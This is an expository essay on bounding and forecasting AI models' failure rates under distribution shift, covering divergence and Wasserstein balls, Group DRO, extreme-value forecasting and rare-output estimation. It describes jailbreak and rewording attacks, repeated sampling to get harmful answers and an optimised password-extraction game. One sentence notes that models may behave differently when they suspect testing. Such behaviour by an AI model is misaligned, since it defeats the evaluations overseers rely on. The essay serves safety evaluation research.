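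A developer computes the bound from a sample, and the distributions in a divergence ball around that sample only reweight the cases it contains. A context with probability 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 test cases. The margins of error for sampling allow for such missing contexts, but not for contexts that P never produces.

If losses have a known maximum M, one can still bound the loss of a group that is partly new. Suppose new contexts make up a fraction ε of the group's cases, and the bound B covers the rest. The group's average loss is then at most

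(1 − ε)B + εM.

With B = 0.02, M = 1 and ε = 5%, this comes to 0.069. The formula assumes total failure in the new contexts, because the test gives no evidence about them.

### More of the same, something new, or a different right answer

Suppose tax questions make up 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations over the test year and 8% in the week before the filing deadline. Their density ratio that week is 16. A bound at α = 5% allows ratios up to 20, so it covers the week as a whole, provided that no single kind of tax question rises more than 20-fold. It does not cover people who ask only about tax, because their ratio is 200.

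Suppose the company now lets users upload photographs of their tax forms. If the test conversations were all text, the photographs have zero probability under P and the bound does not cover them. The bound would be the same whether the chatbot read them perfectly or misread every figure.

In a third kind of change, the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. Suppose Parliament raises the tax-free allowance and the chatbot keeps giving the old figure. Users ask about the allowance as often as before, but the failure rate on that question goes from zero to 100%. This question never occurred with the new correct answer under P, so the bound does not cover this change either.

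The bound covers some changes in the correct answers. Suppose human raters called a certain joke harmful 10% of the time during testing, and a new pool of raters does so 60% of the time. The density ratio is 6 for the joke labeled "harmful" and 0.44 for the joke labeled "harmless", so a bound at α = 5% covers the change. This works because Duchi and Namkoong let the opponent reweight inputs and answers together. The bound on conditional risk that Duchi and colleagues use for training assumes the distribution of answers to a given input stays fixed, so it would not cover the new raters.

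Models may behave differently in real use than when they suspect they are being tested, so P itself may not represent deployment even when the test prompts are realistic.

### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

A *Wasserstein ball* can include new inputs. Its radius limits how far one has to move probability to turn P into Q, where moving it costs the amount moved times the distance. Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. Moving the cases by an average distance of r then changes the average loss by at most Kr, so for every Q in the ball

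E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + Kr.

Suppose a model that recommends drug doses is tested on patients spread evenly between the ages of 50 and 80. Its average loss is 0.10, and the loss changes by at most 0.01 per year of age. Across a ball with a radius of two years, the average loss is then at most 0.12. The ball includes a population in which everyone is two years younger, even though nobody under 50 was in the data.

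However, the same Wasserstein ball leaves out patients over 75, a sixth of the tested population, because shifting the whole population to match that group means changing ages by 12.5 years on average. The group's density ratio is 6, so a subgroup bound at α = 10% covers it easily. A Wasserstein ball protects against small changes to many cases, including changes to values that never occur under P, while a divergence ball protects against large changes in how common the existing cases are.

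The extra reach of a Wasserstein ball depends on information that a divergence ball doesn't need. Someone has to choose a distance between inputs and a radius measured in that distance, and has to know how the loss behaves at untested inputs. Duchi and Namkoong add that Wasserstein problems are tractable only in restricted cases and remain hard to compute.

The choice of distance is a serious problem for text. Two prompts with the same meaning should be close, but Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. K would have to be so large under a distance based on meaning that the bound would be useless.

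### When the minority group changes

Group DRO, which trains on the worst labelled group, protects against changes in the groups' sizes but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. That assumption is risky for a minority group whose few training examples may not represent it well. The method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) also protects against changes within groups. It allows the groups to appear in any proportions and each group's distribution to move within its own Wasserstein ball.

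The method uses the infinite-order version of the distance, which limits how far each case can move rather than the average movement across cases. The radius for a group with n training examples is proportional to 1/√n, so a group of 100 gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. The method measures distance between the network's internal representations of two images, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of difference in content. An image can't move to one with a different label, so the method does not cover changes in the correct answer.

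Jo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting worst-case risk, and training lowers this bound. The bound is the average loss of the worst group after each image's representation is moved, within the radius, to the point where the loss is highest.

To test the method, they changed the smallest group between training and testing in three image datasets. In CelebA, the blond men in the training images wore no glasses and those in the test images all did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds photographed on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In a dataset of coloured digits, the test images of one group were rotated by 90 degrees. Worst-group accuracies were:

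| Dataset | Group DRO, unchanged | Group DRO, minority changed | Jo and colleagues, unchanged | Jo and colleagues, minority changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

(The unchanged Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, since the original dataset lists three species of landbird as waterbirds.)

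Group DRO's accuracy on blond men fell by almost 30 points when they wore glasses, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. The new method recovered less than half of that loss on blond men. On the digits, its advantage over Group DRO was smaller than the variation between Group DRO's runs. The theorem bounds the training objective for whatever the ball contains, but it doesn't establish that blond men with glasses lie inside the ball. Only a test can show whether a particular change falls within it.

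### People who look for failures

Attackers choose their inputs, so no ceiling on the density ratio applies to them. Suppose a chatbot has one *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes it ignore its safety training. The prompt occurs once in a billion conversations under P and always works. The CVaR at α = 1% is then just 1 in 10 million, but an attacker who sends only this prompt succeeds every time.

The attacker's distribution has a density ratio of a billion relative to P, so the bound covers it only if α is at most one in a billion. Attackers can keep searching for rarer prompts, so the relevant level is the limit as α goes to zero. In that limit, CVaR becomes the largest loss that occurs with positive probability under P. With pass/fail losses, CVaR is then 100% if P can produce even one failing input. Attackers may also find inputs that P would never produce, and the bound doesn't cover those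 even in this limit.

A tail bound at a practical α therefore cannot replace a worst-case bound over inputs. A second chatbot with no jailbreak would have a CVaR of zero instead of 1 in 10 million, and no practical number of random tests could distinguish the two chatbots. If the jailbreak prompt becomes public and one conversation in a thousand uses it, the first chatbot's overall failure rate rises a millionfold.

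A worst-case bound has to come from an argument that covers every input, such as a proof, or from a permission system that blocks the harmful action whatever the model outputs. Searching for jailbreaks and finding none is weaker evidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searches can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early, and can also find failures too rare ever to come up in use.

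Attackers may not need an unusual prompt. Angell and colleagues gave five small models with safety training 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average is a small risk for an ordinary user, but someone who automates 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

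### Forecasting from the highest observed risks

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to show up in an evaluation of limited size. They start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model responds with a particular bad behaviour. This is the prompt's conditional risk. Even if no test answer was harmful, some prompts have a higher p than others, and the method extrapolates from the highest values.

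1. Estimate p for each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n would exceed in use.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has −log p of at most 16, and one in 1,000 has at most 8. If this trend continues as a straight line on log-log axes, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the lowest −log p. The highest p therefore grows from 0.03% among 1,000 prompts to 1.8% among 10,000, 14% among 100,000 and 37% among a million. The forecast for n prompts is the value-at-risk of the conditional risk at α = 1/n, a level for which the evaluation has no data.

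Theory gives some support for the straight line. The highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

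Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted three quarters of the time whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, P. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new settings. The method can therefore extrapolate from the sample to rarer prompts in P, but its forecasts may not hold if the distribution changes.

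The forecast can fail even within P. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace errors of this kind to two assumptions. The tail must stay close to a straight line, and the evaluation must include the kinds of prompt that cause the highest risks in use. In a game they built to break the second assumption, users try to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised by a computer search. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contains no optimised attack, so the line describes only the ordinary attempts, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one.

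Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very close in KL divergence or Wasserstein distance and still have very different tails. A small radius therefore keeps averages close without keeping the worst case in a large deployment close. For example, suppose a failing prompt has probability one in a billion in the evaluation and one in a million in use. The KL divergence between the two distributions can be as small as 0.000006, and the average failure rate rises by less than one in a million, but the expected number of failures in ten million conversations rises from 0.01 to ten.

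To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that the highest risks in the large set can be predicted from the small one. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The new tests contained only the kinds of prompt used in training, so they don't show what happens with a new kind.

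### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a given token (a word or piece of a word), for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish word fragments. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they used about 4.3 billion runs to determine the true probability.

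One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having sampled them too often. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any such input. Its best version splits the model's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

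Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. They also sampled each input's tokens independently, whereas tokens in real text depend on each other, and they studied only single-token outputs, while a harmful answer may need hundreds of tokens.

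*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

Their own method divides a rare event into a series of likelier ones. It keeps the internal states closest to producing the token, generates new states near them, and repeats. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate,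 a bias that may be useful for a safety limit.

Better estimates of this kind would make a much wider P practical. Wu and Hilton suggest one wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could meet in use. New contexts would then be inside the support, but with tiny probabilities. The models they studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all 20-token prompts were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^(−94). To rule out even one failing prompt, one would have to show that the failure rate is below 10^(−94), but these methods have been tested only down to 10^(−9).

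### One wording per context

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

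The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family. These models solved every family at least once in four tries, so the lower score was not due to a lack of ability.

Part of the fall comes from requiring more answers to be right. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer gets four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. So we can't tell from the fall alone whether the models fail at random, like the erratic chatbot, or on particular variants, like the patchy one. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries.

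Angell and colleagues separated the effect of wording from chance by estimating the probability of a harmful answer for each wording. They had one model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, another model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million probability of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% probability with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average risk would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the risk with the original wording.

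They also used estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the unseen 70%, and the forecast was good. But if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The test would then show only that the method extends to new wordings of familiar requests.

A test set with one fixed wording per context gives every other wording a probability of zero, so the limit set by P's support applies even to familiar topics. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help. In the Phi-4 example, 1,000 runs of the original wording would have a 99.9% chance of showing no harmful answer. If the tester drew one of the 26 wordings at random for each run, that chance would be below 0.1%. Randomly sampling wordings from real users would estimate the context's actual risk, but 1,000 samples would probably miss a wording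 that only one user in a million chooses.
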